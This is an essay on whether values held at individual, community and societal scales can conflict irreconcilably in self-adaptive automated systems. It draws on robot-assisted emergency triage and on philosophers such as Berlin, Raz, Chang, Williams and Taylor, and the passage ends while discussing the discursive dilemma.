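# Whether individual, community and societal values can conflict irreconcilably in automated socio-technical systems

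## What are values at different scales, and how does an automated system come to balance them?

Automated systems that adjust their own behaviour now help to run hospitals, schools, roads and online services. The people who use these systems, work beside them or are affected by them care about different things, and a setting that suits one person may harm a neighbourhood or breach a national rule. Software engineers have therefore begun to ask how such systems can balance the values of individuals, communities and societies. This is as much a problem of moral and political philosophy as of engineering, because software can find a balance only if one exists.

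### Values, needs, norms and scales

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, software and machines that produce an outcome together. In a hospital emergency department, for example, nurses, doctors, patients, record-keeping software and blood-pressure monitors all affect the order in which people receive treatment, and nobody could predict that order from the software alone. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) treats continuous evolution as a basic characteristic of such systems. It also finds that methods for designing and evaluating them concentrate on the wellbeing of people inside the system, and so give too little weight to fairness towards people outside it who are affected. For an emergency department, that might mean the family doctor who has to see everyone the hospital sends away.

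A value is something that a person or group treats as worth protecting or pursuing, such as privacy or fairness. Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, review several attempts by psychologists to list human values. Milton Rokeach counted 36, some of them ends in themselves, such as freedom, and others ways of behaving, such as honesty. Shalom Schwartz proposed ten universal categories, including security, benevolence and tradition. A need, unlike a value, is something a person requires whether or not they value it, as an unconscious patient needs oxygen. A norm is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about what people may or must do. Norms often protect values. For example, the rule that a doctor must ask for consent protects a patient's control over their own body. But people also follow norms whose original purpose they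 have forgotten.

The scale of a value or norm is the level at which people hold it or at which it applies: individual, community or society. Community and society are not sharply distinct. Boltz and colleagues treat nations, regions and societies as kinds of community, each with the authority to make rules that express a broader consensus. On this view a town, a profession and a nation are all communities, and the nation differs mainly in that its rules bind everyone in its territory, including people who reject the values behind them. Communities also overlap. A nurse may be a Catholic, a trade unionist, a resident of Scarborough and a British citizen, so values at different scales can conflict within one person.

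### How a system adapts itself

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while running. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users care about. The managing system monitors the managed system and adjusts it when circumstances change. It does this through a feedback loop that engineers call MAPE-K, after its four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share.

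Software could manage the queue in an emergency department by repeating four steps. In the monitoring step, it records the number of people waiting, their vital signs and the number of staff on duty. In the analysis step, it compares these data with its goals, for instance that no urgent patient should wait more than ten minutes. If the department is missing that goal, the software works out what it could change. It might shorten the questionnaire, call another nurse to the desk or give more weight to a patient's age. In the planning step, it chooses the best of these options and prepares the necessary actions, which it carries out in the execution step before the loop starts again. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which typically includes descriptions of the system and its surroundings that the software consults while it runs. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025)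 calls these descriptions runtime models.

The loop usually runs without human intervention, although designers can involve a person in any step. Researchers are also adding large language models to it. Li and colleagues survey work in which these models turn untidy records into structured data, reason about possible adaptations, and use feedback to infer users' preferences. Such a system could take account of a wish that a patient expressed in ordinary speech, whereas an older one could only offer a menu.

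Values enter the loop through the goals, which somebody has to choose, and through the ranking of options, which the software needs in order to pick the best one. Ranking is easy when the only aim is to keep a server from overloading, but much harder when one option protects privacy and another shortens the wait.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose that engineers treat people's ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system would gather, monitor and revise as people and situations change. Their example is a drone that surveys the natural environment and adjusts its path in flight. More frequent flights yield better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on nearby residents' privacy. They admit that such requirements differ from technical ones. Engineers can measure whether a server replies within a second,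 but there may be no clear test of whether a drone has respected a village's privacy.

### Hard and soft ethics

Engineers commonly narrow the problem by separating what is negotiable from what is not. They use "hard ethics" for the requirements of law, regulation and settled social norms, and "soft ethics" for the moral preferences of individuals and groups. Autili and colleagues treat hard ethics as setting the limits of the system's permissible behaviour. Aviation rules, for example, determine where the drone may fly. Several flight plans within those limits may be ethically defensible, and soft ethics guides the choice among them.

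The terms come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who meant something different by them. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) describes hard ethics as the moral reasoning that shapes or challenges law, as in the campaign against apartheid legislation. Under hard ethics, people may be obliged to do what the law forbids. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black American who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond complying with the law. He adds that it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments or companies disregard human rights.

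Parks's refusal was an exercise of hard ethics in Floridi's sense but a violation of it in the engineers' sense. A system built on the engineers' scheme would have had to treat her conviction as a preference that the rules overrode. The scheme therefore works best where the law is broadly just, and people who think a particular law unjust cannot contest it through the system itself.

Settled social norms are also hard to classify, because a norm may be settled in one community and unknown in the next. If a religious group has a firm rule about who may touch whom, a designer could class the rule as hard ethics because the group regards it as binding, or as soft ethics because the wider society does not. That choice can decide the outcome before any balancing begins, because the software may trade off only soft requirements.

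### An example: robot-assisted triage

Boltz and colleagues illustrate the problem with triage, in which an emergency department ranks patients by medical urgency to decide whom to treat first. In their example, the Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted Triage (DAISY), an arriving patient can register with a robot or queue for a nurse. The robot collects symptoms and vital signs and passes them to a planning system responsible for triage decisions. Boltz and colleagues name three dangers. The system might pursue the wrong objectives, for example by collecting so much information that its questions amount to surveillance. Its data and algorithms might disadvantage some demographic groups. It might also neglect human values, including cultural norms and the need for emotional support.

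The fully self-adaptive triage service in the example is a thought experiment, but a more modest prototype of DAISY exists. According to the University of York's *DAISY* project page, the software guides patients through measuring their own temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and they answer questions about their symptoms. An algorithm based on rules written by clinicians then suggests possible assessments, investigations and simple treatments, which the treating clinician confirms, adds to or removes. A pilot began at Scarborough Hospital in March 2025. Only willing patients took part, and staff treated them solely on the clinician's diagnosis, according to the York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025). The ClinicalTrials.gov entry for DAISY records that the study ended in March 2026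 with 156 participants.

Simpler forms of automated triage are spreading faster. In mid-2026 NHS England was pressing hospitals to install screens where arriving patients enter their symptoms and medical history. LBC's *Health bosses introducing 'iPad-style check-ins' for A&E patients* reported that 18 hospital sites already had them and that a trial in East Lancashire had cut waiting times by nearly half. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which describes an evaluation in progress, notes that some parts of the health service already use AI in triage but that little is known about what works and for whom.

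What people want from such a service depends on their position in relation to it. The fullest evidence comes from *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with nine practitioners with emergency experience in the English health service. The sample is small, the interviewees had to imagine a system still under development, and what they said about patients is second-hand. Even so, the interviews show how varied the demands are.

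By this account, patients want prompt treatment, but they also want someone to notice and reassure them. One practitioner said that "the biggest intervention that we give our patient is reassurance". Another doubted that anyone could build a rapport with a robot. Yet some interviewees thought that patients might disclose domestic abuse or an embarrassing injury more readily to a machine that could not judge them. Patients may also hold values unrelated to their own care. Boltz and colleagues imagine a compassionate patient who wants to give up their place in the queue to someone older.

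Townsend and colleagues report that 26,531 emergency patients in England waited more than twelve hours in June 2023, compared with 416 in June 2019. The clinicians they interviewed wanted more time and hoped that DAISY would take over routine questions. They also wanted to keep control of decisions, to know the reasons for a suggested diagnosis, and to keep using what several of them called gut feeling, the sense that a patient is very ill even though all the numbers look normal. Boltz and colleagues also list working conditions, such as overtime and how managers collect and use productivity figures.

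Cultural, linguistic and age groups want the service to work for people like them. The interviewees worried that the robot would misunderstand strong accents or patients who are hard of hearing, and campaigners for older people told LBC that many would struggle with a screen. *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, described DAISY to participants and asked them about possible harm both to themselves and to other members of their groups.

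Society makes its demands mainly through law. Data protection rules limit what information the hospital may collect and how it may use it. Patients must be able to give informed consent. Boltz and colleagues also expect the system to follow the legal framework for triage and to allocate scarce staff and equipment equitably.

These demands conflict in ordinary cases. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives sample requirements for DAISY as SLEEC rules, which are machine-checkable rules, with listed exceptions, that express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. One rule calls for an examination within 30 minutes of meeting the patient, unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids examining a patient who belongs to "religion X", unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency.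 Suppose a calm patient of that religion arrives with a vague pain and gives no instructions. The clinical rule then calls for an examination that the cultural rule forbids. The emergency exception may not help, since staff often discover an emergency by examining the patient.

The compassionate patient creates a less obvious conflict. Suppose a man who is third in the queue swaps places with an elderly woman who is eighth. The four people between them have as many patients ahead of them as before, but one of those patients is now someone the staff had judged to be in less urgent need than they are. The man acted on his own values and gave up his own place, but the others can no longer be sure that patients are seen in order of urgency.

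Fairness and privacy also conflict. To find out whether the system ranks one ethnic group too low, the hospital has to record patients' ethnicity and compare results across groups, but a patient may reasonably feel that their ethnicity is none of the hospital's business. Clinicians' experience can also work against a patient. The practitioners whom Townsend and colleagues interviewed valued local knowledge, including who in the area was a known drug offender. This may help staff interpret symptoms correctly, but it may also lead them to discount the pain of someone who is telling the truth.

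### The claim and what it leaves open

Boltz and colleagues conclude from cases like these that self-adaptive socio-technical systems require mechanisms for balancing diverse needs, values and ethics at the individual, community and societal levels. They sketch an architecture in which software intermediaries negotiate between people and the system, and an outside auditor checks the results. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites their paper for its emphasis on ethical balance at the three levels.

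A balancing mechanism is useful only if a balance exists, and the 2024 paper does not establish that one always does. It recognises that a person's ethics may prove incompatible with the system's goals, and recommends a fallback that limits the system's role or blocks it altogether. In the emergency department, though, switching off the software would leave a nurse with the same conflict, since the nurse would still have to decide whom to see first. Autili and colleagues go further and describe conflicts among human, societal and environmental concerns as "often incommensurable", a term philosophers use for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Autili and colleagues leave open which methods of resolving such conflicts would be appropriate.

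The triage software will always produce an order of patients, because a queue needs one. Here, an order counts as a balance only if everyone affected has reason to accept it, including those who would have preferred another. With good enough rules, information and design, does such a balance exist in every conflict between individuals, communities and societies? If not, who may decide, what do they owe to the people whose values are overridden, and how far may the system keep changing its own behaviour without asking those people?

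## When is a value conflict irreconcilable, and when is it only hard?

The cause of a conflict largely determines whether there is a balance that everyone affected could accept. Some conflicts in an emergency department would disappear if the hospital hired another nurse or rewrote a rule. They may be very hard to resolve, because nurses cost money and some people will defend the existing rule, but they are not irreconcilable. A conflict is irreconcilable when every available option leaves a valid claim unmet, and no ranking that all parties have reason to accept determines which claim should go unmet.

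### Five sources of conflict

Scarcity is the most familiar source of value conflict. Two patients with chest pain arrive together, and the department has one free heart monitor. A second monitor would end the conflict. Without it, the staff must choose. If only one patient is in obvious danger, both may still have reason to accept a rule that puts the more urgent case first, because either of them could have needed it.

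Conflicts also arise because people write rules at different times and for different purposes. In the sample requirements for DAISY, a clinical rule and a cultural rule give opposite instructions about examining the same patient. Stating which rule takes priority would remove the inconsistency, and sometimes that is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with a case from Plato in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. People ought to return what they borrow, but the danger clearly matters more here. The DAISY case is less simple. If the patient can answer, asking them would probably resolve it. If not, the robot can follow a priority rule, but whoever drafted that rule has chosen between the patient's faith and safety without reconciling them.

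Incentives can set people against each other even when they share the same values. A patient who learns that the software gives weight to reported pain has a reason to exaggerate. If many do so, staff learn very little from the reports, and patients who describe their pain accurately wait longest. All the patients might prefer that everyone reported honestly. The hospital could remove this conflict by reducing the benefit of exaggerating, for instance by relying more on measured vital signs.

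Other conflicts arise because nobody can rank the options. Suppose the department has to decide whether the robot should ask every patient about violence at home. Asking would identify some people in danger, but it would also intrude on many who came in with a sprained wrist and consider their marriage private. More money would not help, the law permits either policy, and nobody is cheating. The staff may know all the relevant facts and still find that neither policy is better and that the two are not equally good. To remove the conflict, they would need a new option, such as a way of asking that nobody minded, or a change in what people care about.

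Finally, reasonable people may keep disagreeing. For example, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old may need treatment equally urgently when only one doctor is free. Some people think the younger patient should go first because she has more life to lose. Others think that age never weakens a person's claim to treatment. Each side has a definite ranking, but the rankings differ. The conflict would end if one side persuaded the other. Otherwise, they can only agree on who should decide, or how. The political philosopher John Rawls expected every free society to contain disagreements of this kind.

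Real conflicts usually have several of these causes at once. The argument about age would not matter if two doctors were free. It therefore helps to ask what conflict would remain if the hospital had enough staff, consistent rules and sensible incentives. Isaiah Berlin made a similar distinction at the start of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, arguing that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and those are technical rather than political. Scarcity, badly drafted rules and perverse incentives can divide people who agree about ends, while unrankable options and lasting disagreement concern the ends themselves, or how much of one to give up for another.

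### Berlin's case for value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are many ultimate values, that they can conflict, and that no single value underlies them all. Berlin ends his 1958 lecture by attacking the opposite belief, that all genuine values must be compatible. He argues that nobody has proved this, so we have to rely on experience, where we face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute". He adds that putting all values on one scale would treat moral decisions as something a slide rule could make.

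Thirty years later Berlin went further, in an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. He argued that a world in which all good things coexist is incoherent, not just unattainable. Strict justice towards an offender leaves no room for mercy, and someone who replies that the two would coincide in a perfect world has changed the meaning of the words. Similarly, a hospital cannot keep a patient's secrets absolutely and also warn everyone the patient might infect, however much staff or computing power it has.

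Berlin found such clashes between cultures, between groups within a culture, between two people and within one person. But he denied that this made values a matter of taste. If one person prefers coffee and another champagne, there is nothing to discuss, but people can understand and criticise values they do not share. He also held that some practices, such as slavery and torture for pleasure, allow no compromise. Pluralism therefore does not oblige a hospital to balance every demand. A patient who insists that nurses see white people first has no valid claim for the triage software to weigh.

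If values cannot all be fully realised together, as Berlin argued, then some choices involve a real loss. One option may still be best, although people sometimes read his argument as ruling that out. Berlin thought that people could reduce conflicts between values by trading one against another, that some claims are stronger than others in a concrete situation, and that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering. He did assert that human goals are not all commensurable, but he offered little argument for it, and later philosophers tried to supply one.

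### The small improvement test

In 1986 Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, so they are incommensurable in the sense used by Raz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* instead uses the word for things that share no unit of measurement, which people can often still compare. For example, giving money to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car even though nobody can say by how many units. The argument here concerns Raz's stronger notion.

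The best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's 1945 lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism*. A student of Sartre's had lost his elder brother in the German offensive of 1940. His father leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, and his mother lived alone with him and had no other consolation. He could stay with her or go to England to join the Free French Forces. Staying would certainly help her, but leaving might achieve nothing, since he could get stuck in a camp in Spain or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre described the first option as serving one individual and the second as serving a national collectivity, so the student faced a conflict between individual and societal values.

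Sartre argued that no doctrine could tell the student whether to stay with his mother or leave to fight. The Christian command to love his neighbour did not settle it, because both his mother and his fellow fighters were neighbours. Kant's ethics forbade treating people merely as means, but the student risked doing that to whichever side he deserted. He could not rely on the strength of his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose.

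The student's difficulty might have been mere uncertainty about what would happen. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, therefore supposes that he had good estimates of how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still found neither course better. That leaves the possibility of a tie, which philosophers try to exclude with the small improvement test. Let A be joining the Free French and B staying at home. Let A+ be joining on slightly better terms, say with a week less to wait in Spain. The test has three premises:

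1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose A and B are equally good. Anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other, just as anyone taller than one of two people of the same height is taller than both. A+ is better than A, so it would have to be better than B too. Premise 3 rules this out, so A and B are not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other. They are therefore incommensurable.

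In a real tie, though, a small improvement to either option settles the choice. If two equally well-equipped ambulances would reach a patient at the same moment, and one then gains a minute, the dispatcher should send that one. The question about violence at home seems more like the student's choice. Slightly gentler wording would improve the policy of asking everyone, but staff who could not rank the two policies before probably still could not.

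### Is there always a best answer?

The test is only as reliable as its premises, which are judgements the student could have got wrong. Several groups of philosophers think he did, or that the judgements have another explanation.

Monists hold that one measure, such as wellbeing, underlies all values. Reiff, in *Incommensurability and moral value*, groups them with people who accept many separate values but think them commensurable. The monist can point out that people compare very different goods all the time. Almost everyone would put up with an embarrassing question to save a life, but almost nobody would accept a humiliating search to save a minute. If people can make both comparisons, there must be a point in between where the gain exactly offsets the loss. Institutions cannot avoid finding such points. A hospital that sets its staffing level has decided how much extra waiting it will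 accept to save money. On this view, the student faced a difficult calculation, and his failure to finish it does not show that it had no answer.

Pluralists can accept both comparisons and deny that there is an exact point of balance between them. There may be a range of cases in which neither option is better, and in which slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. A staffing level shows the rate of exchange the hospital adopted, but not that the rate was correct. Monism may not guarantee a single ranking either. Chang argues in her *Introduction* to a collection on the subject that a single value can have different qualities. The drowsy pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of hearing good news are both pleasures, but it is not obvious that they differ only in amount. More of a value is also not always better, since a person can be too friendly.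 A monist therefore still has to show that all amounts and qualities of the one value fall into a single order.

Other critics appeal to the logic of comparison. Given any two people, one is at least as tall as the other. If every comparative adjective works this way, "better" does too, and incommensurability is impossible. A pluralist can reply that height has only one dimension, while health has several. If one patient has asthma and another has a bad knee, it is much less clear that one must be at least as healthy as the other.

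Epistemicists hold that a best option exists but that nobody knows which it is. If two large heaps of gravel look about the same size, you cannot tell which is heavier, even after someone adds a pebble to one. Yet either one is heavier or they weigh the same. The student's judgements would follow the same pattern if joining were slightly better than staying and he could not see it. His mistake would be to conclude that joining is not better because he cannot see that it is. This objection is serious because people report the same kind of judgements when they are merely ignorant.

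Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict all the consequences exactly. This answers the view that the student lacked facts about Spain or his mother's health, but not the view that he lacked moral knowledge, such as how much a son owes his mother. An epistemicist who holds the second view still has to explain what would make joining better and what would show that it was. Nobody has described either, whereas scales would show which heap of gravel is heavier.

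Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly not, but for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs would not help. "Better" may be vague in the same way. It would then be neither true nor false that the student should prefer to join, and likewise for staying. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the test cannot distinguish this situation from true incomparability, and Gustafsson (2013) also argues that the test fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. This explanation is simpler because we already accept that many words are vague, so it does not need a new and rather mysterious relation between options.

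The philosopher John Broome argues more boldly that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is more true that x is better than y than that y is better than x, then x is better. By analogy, one object is heavier than another if it tips a balance even slightly. Chang replies that the principle is plausible only for qualities that come in units, as weight does, and that there is little reason to think all values are like that. Gustafsson is sympathetic to the appeal to vagueness but also offers a counterexample to the principle. The claim that some hard choices are vague has therefore withstood criticism better than the claim that all of them must be.

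Chang accepts the test but concludes from it that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers have generally assumed that those are the only ways to compare, but she proposes a fourth, which she calls being on a par. Her example begins with Mozart, who was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the one before, leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that so small a step could never turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. Mozart must therefore be comparable with Michelangelo too, and since neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, they are on a par. Critics may distrust this argument because similar steps can be used to argue that removing grains of sand one at a time never destroys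 a heap.

These theories differ in how much they matter to people who lose out in an emergency department. If monism is true, and somebody discovers the single measure of value and can justify it to everyone, many conflicts that look irreconcilable are not. Epistemicism offers less, because an undiscovered best answer is a good reason to keep looking, but the hospital cannot use it to justify a patient's loss until someone finds it. If "better" is vague, two people may draw the line in different places without either making a mistake, so the hospital has to decide something that the facts leave open.

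An option can also be a justified choice without being the best. Raz held that reasons often permit several options, and that people then choose one by an act of will. The economist Amartya Sen required only that no alternative be better than the option chosen. Chang disagrees when options are wholly incomparable, but thinks people can choose between options that are on a par by committing to one, which gives them new reasons to stick to it.

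Commitment matters because repeated choices can go wrong. Suppose a department asks everyone about violence at home, later stops asking, and then starts again with a clumsier question. If small changes in wording never settle whether asking is better than not asking, each policy change is permissible by itself, but together they leave the department with a worse version of its original policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that whoever rejects an option also rejects inferior versions of it, and may return to one only by disowning the earlier choice. Under this rule, a system that adjusts itself continually would have to record what it has already rejected.

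### Plural values, unrankable options and disagreement

None of these three things guarantees either of the others, though people often confuse them. A choice can involve many values and still be easy. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. These options serve different values, and each is better than the other in some respect, but nobody finds the choice hard. Similarly, a patient who has stopped breathing comes before one who wants more privacy while filling in a form. Incommensurability is a relation between particular options, not between values in general, so it would be a mistake to say that privacy and speed are incommensurable and conclude that no triage policy is better than any other.

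Unrankable options also don't make people disagree by themselves. Sartre's student faced such a choice with nobody to disagree with, and a whole department might agree that neither policy on asking about violence is better and be content to copy the hospital down the road. Where little is at stake, people may not mind tossing a coin. Wang suggests that an arbitrary choice is perfectly suitable when someone cannot rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona, though it seems unfitting in the student's case. An unrankable choice becomes a conflict between people when they bear different losses or care about different ones. The wife of a violent man and the patient with a sprained wrist might both admit that neither policy is better overall, and each still have a strong reason to want the one that suits her.

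People can disagree even when the options can be ranked. Those who argue about whether young patients should go first may each be certain of the answer, and one side may be wrong. But if neither side can show the other a mistake, neither has a ranking that the other has reason to accept, and the conflict can be irreconcilable even if a correct ranking exists. Reiff holds that we are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on which conception of morality we adopt. If so, people may disagree reasonably even about whether a particular choice has a best answer.

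### What a justified choice leaves owing

Even when it is clear what to do, the losing side may still have a claim. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued this in his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false stops believing it, but when someone can meet only one of two obligations, choosing one does not show that the other was never a real obligation. Philosophers call what remains of the unmet obligation the moral remainder. It may include regret, an explanation or compensation.

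Williams had to show that such conflicts are logically possible. Suppose that a nurse ought to stay with a frightened child and ought to attend to a man in pain, but cannot do both. A standard rule in the logic of obligation, called agglomeration, implies that she ought to do both. But another common principle is that people are obliged to do only what they can, which implies that she is not obliged to do both. One way to avoid this contradiction is to deny that she had two obligations. Williams instead kept both obligations and gave up agglomeration. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) defends Williams's account of conflict but rejects this remedy as too crude, because it abandons every use of the rule. If the nurse ought to wash her hands and ought to put on gloves, we would normally want to conclude that she ought to do both.

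One of Williams's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so his fleet could sail to Troy. Even someone who thought he chose rightly would expect him to feel more than ordinary disappointment. But such feelings are uncertain evidence. R. M. Hare, in the Tanner Lectures, discusses an officer who decides he ought to drop depth charges and feels anguish about it. Hare agrees that we should think worse of the man if he felt nothing, but explains such feelings as the lasting effect of a good upbringing. A person brought up never to break promises will feel uneasy about breaking one even when he is right to break it. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated.

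The case for a remainder is stronger if it starts from the people who lose out rather than from how the decision-makers feel. A man with a broken wrist waits five hours in an emergency department while the staff treat heart attacks. They are right to treat those first, and he may well agree, but he is still in pain. His claim to treatment was valid when he arrived and nothing has cancelled it since, so the department owes him painkillers, an honest explanation of the delay and someone to check that he is not getting worse.

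His case also shows that a moral remainder is not a sign of incommensurability, because the options were easy to rank. A remainder can also arise from a perfect tie. If two patients have equally strong claims to the last ventilator, both may accept a lottery as fair, but the hospital will still owe something to the one who loses. A remainder can therefore follow a conflict that was irreconcilable, merely hard, or not hard at all. If triage software deletes a claim after giving someone else priority, the staff will have no record of what they still owe and to whom.

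## Do communities and societies have values of their own, beyond those of their members?

The hospital owes painkillers to the man with the broken wrist because he is in pain. It is less obvious that the hospital could owe anything to a town, a religion or a nation, as distinct from its members.

Suppose patients in a Welsh-speaking town answer the triage software's questions faster in English. Nearly all of them speak both languages, so the software first makes English the default and later drops Welsh. No patient loses much. But a language may not survive if people stop using it in hospitals, shops and offices, and some residents will feel that shorter waits do not make up for that loss.

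If a community's values are only the sum of its members' values, this conflict is between people who care more about Welsh and people who care more about a short wait. It might still be irreconcilable, but the community is not a separate party to it, and protecting the community has no weight beyond what its members' values give it. Software that scored each option for individuals, for the community and for society, and then added the scores, would count the community's members three times. If communities do have values of their own, software that considered only individuals would leave those values out.

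### The individualist case

The philosopher Michael Hartney holds that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value", a view he calls value-individualism. On this view, communities matter because of what they contribute to people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* collects several arguments against giving groups standing of their own. One is that groups have members who feel but feel nothing themselves, so nobody can hurt the Welsh language, for example. Another is that only individuals literally reason, decide and have values. A third is that groups lack clear boundaries. The community in the Welsh example might be the fluent speakers, everyone in the town or the whole of Wales, and the choice among these could determine what "the community" wants. A fourth is that rights exist partly to protect individuals from being overpowered by larger numbers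 of people, and that protection weakens if a large group can claim rights of its own against a single person.

Individualists need not believe that people form their values alone, though critics sometimes read them that way. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, separates the claim that only individuals matter ultimately from two others: that only individuals and their properties exist, and that facts about individuals explain everything social. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. An individualist may therefore agree that nobody could value Welsh poetry without a community of speakers, and may support policies that help the whole community.

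These arguments are less convincing to someone who doubts their starting assumption, that nothing can have value except through someone's life. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that liberal critics ignore his defence of collective rights because most of them are already committed to moral individualism. The fact that a language cannot suffer shows that it has no value of its own only if that starting assumption is true, and the assumption is disputed. Miodrag Jovanović, for example, holds that national, linguistic and religious groups can have a value that does not depend on their members' wellbeing. Deneulin and Townsend (2007), in *Public Goods, Global Public Goods and the Common Good*, likewise argue that the good life exists in the lives of communities as well as in those of individuals.

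### Taylor's irreducibly social goods

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued for a view of this kind in his essay *Irreducibly Social Goods*, which attacks the belief that every good must in the end belong to some individual. Rothfork traces the main steps of the argument in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, a set of teaching notes on the essay.

Taylor distinguishes plain events from events that have meaning. A toothache hurts whatever language the sufferer speaks, but a word means something only within a shared language. Many things people value are like words in this respect. A Welsh pun or a well-judged apology is good in its particular way only because of an understanding that a culture has developed. Taylor thinks it is a confusion to accept this and still treat the culture as just an instrument for producing good experiences. A different painkiller may bring the same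 relief, but nothing except the culture could produce these goods, and people often cannot tell what the goods are until they have spent years taking part. He concludes that if the experiences are worth having, the culture is worth fostering for itself.

Friendship is a simpler example of a common good in the strict sense, which, as Hoipkemier (2018) explains Taylor's idea, is good "for us" rather than simply for me and for you. Neither friend can enjoy the friendship alone. Clean air is different, as the legal philosopher Denise Réaume points out. Everyone in a town shares it, but it would do each person just as much good if nobody else enjoyed it.

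Individualists reply that Taylor has shown what such goods require, but not whom they are good for. A duet needs two players, but it may be worth playing only because of what it brings to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says of cultures that a good people can have only together can still be in the interests of each. Even if this reply is right, much of Taylor's argument still holds. Welsh is part of its speakers' good lives, not a replaceable means to them. But this doesn't show that Welsh would be good apart from those lives. Suppose the last speakers of a language give it up gladly, and nobody ever misses it. A value-individualist would see no loss, whereas Jovanović could say that something valuable had gone. Taylor's argument doesn't settle which view is right, because it starts from experiences that people find worth having.

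Adding up individual preferences, a common way of measuring values, can miss part of what people value. For example, software could ask each patient how many extra minutes they would wait for a Welsh questionnaire, and add up the answers. The total would measure what people would give up to use Welsh themselves that afternoon, but not how much they valued living in a town where others used it too.

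Joseph Raz showed how a community could have a claim that none of its members has alone, without treating the community as a separate being. On his account, a group has a collective right when three conditions hold: people's interests justify placing a duty on someone else; they have those interests as members of a group, in a good that the group shares; and no single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty. The encyclopedia's example is a city with dangerous traffic, where the combined interest of all the pedestrians might oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, though one pedestrian's interest in safety could not. Similarly, one Welsh speaker who also speaks English may have no right to a Welsh questionnaire, while ten thousand of them together do.

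Such a right belongs to the members jointly, and their number affects its strength. The paper *Group rights and shared interests* observes that this approach treats nations and stamp collectors alike. A nation can still have the stronger claim, but only because its members have more at stake or there are more of them.

### Groups that reach their own conclusions

Courts, churches and hospital boards, unlike the speakers of a language, have procedures for making decisions as a group, and they can reach conclusions that most of their members reject. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges, an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. The law makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached a contract of that kind.

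| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant loses, because a majority accepts each premise. The court then holds a judgement that two of its three members reject.

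A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise has majority support. If the group votes on the premises separately, it will therefore approve the sacrifice, although all three workers oppose it.

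List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. Mongin (2012) sharply distinguishes this dilemma from the doctrinal paradox, legal scholars' name for the fact that a court's two procedures can produce different verdicts.

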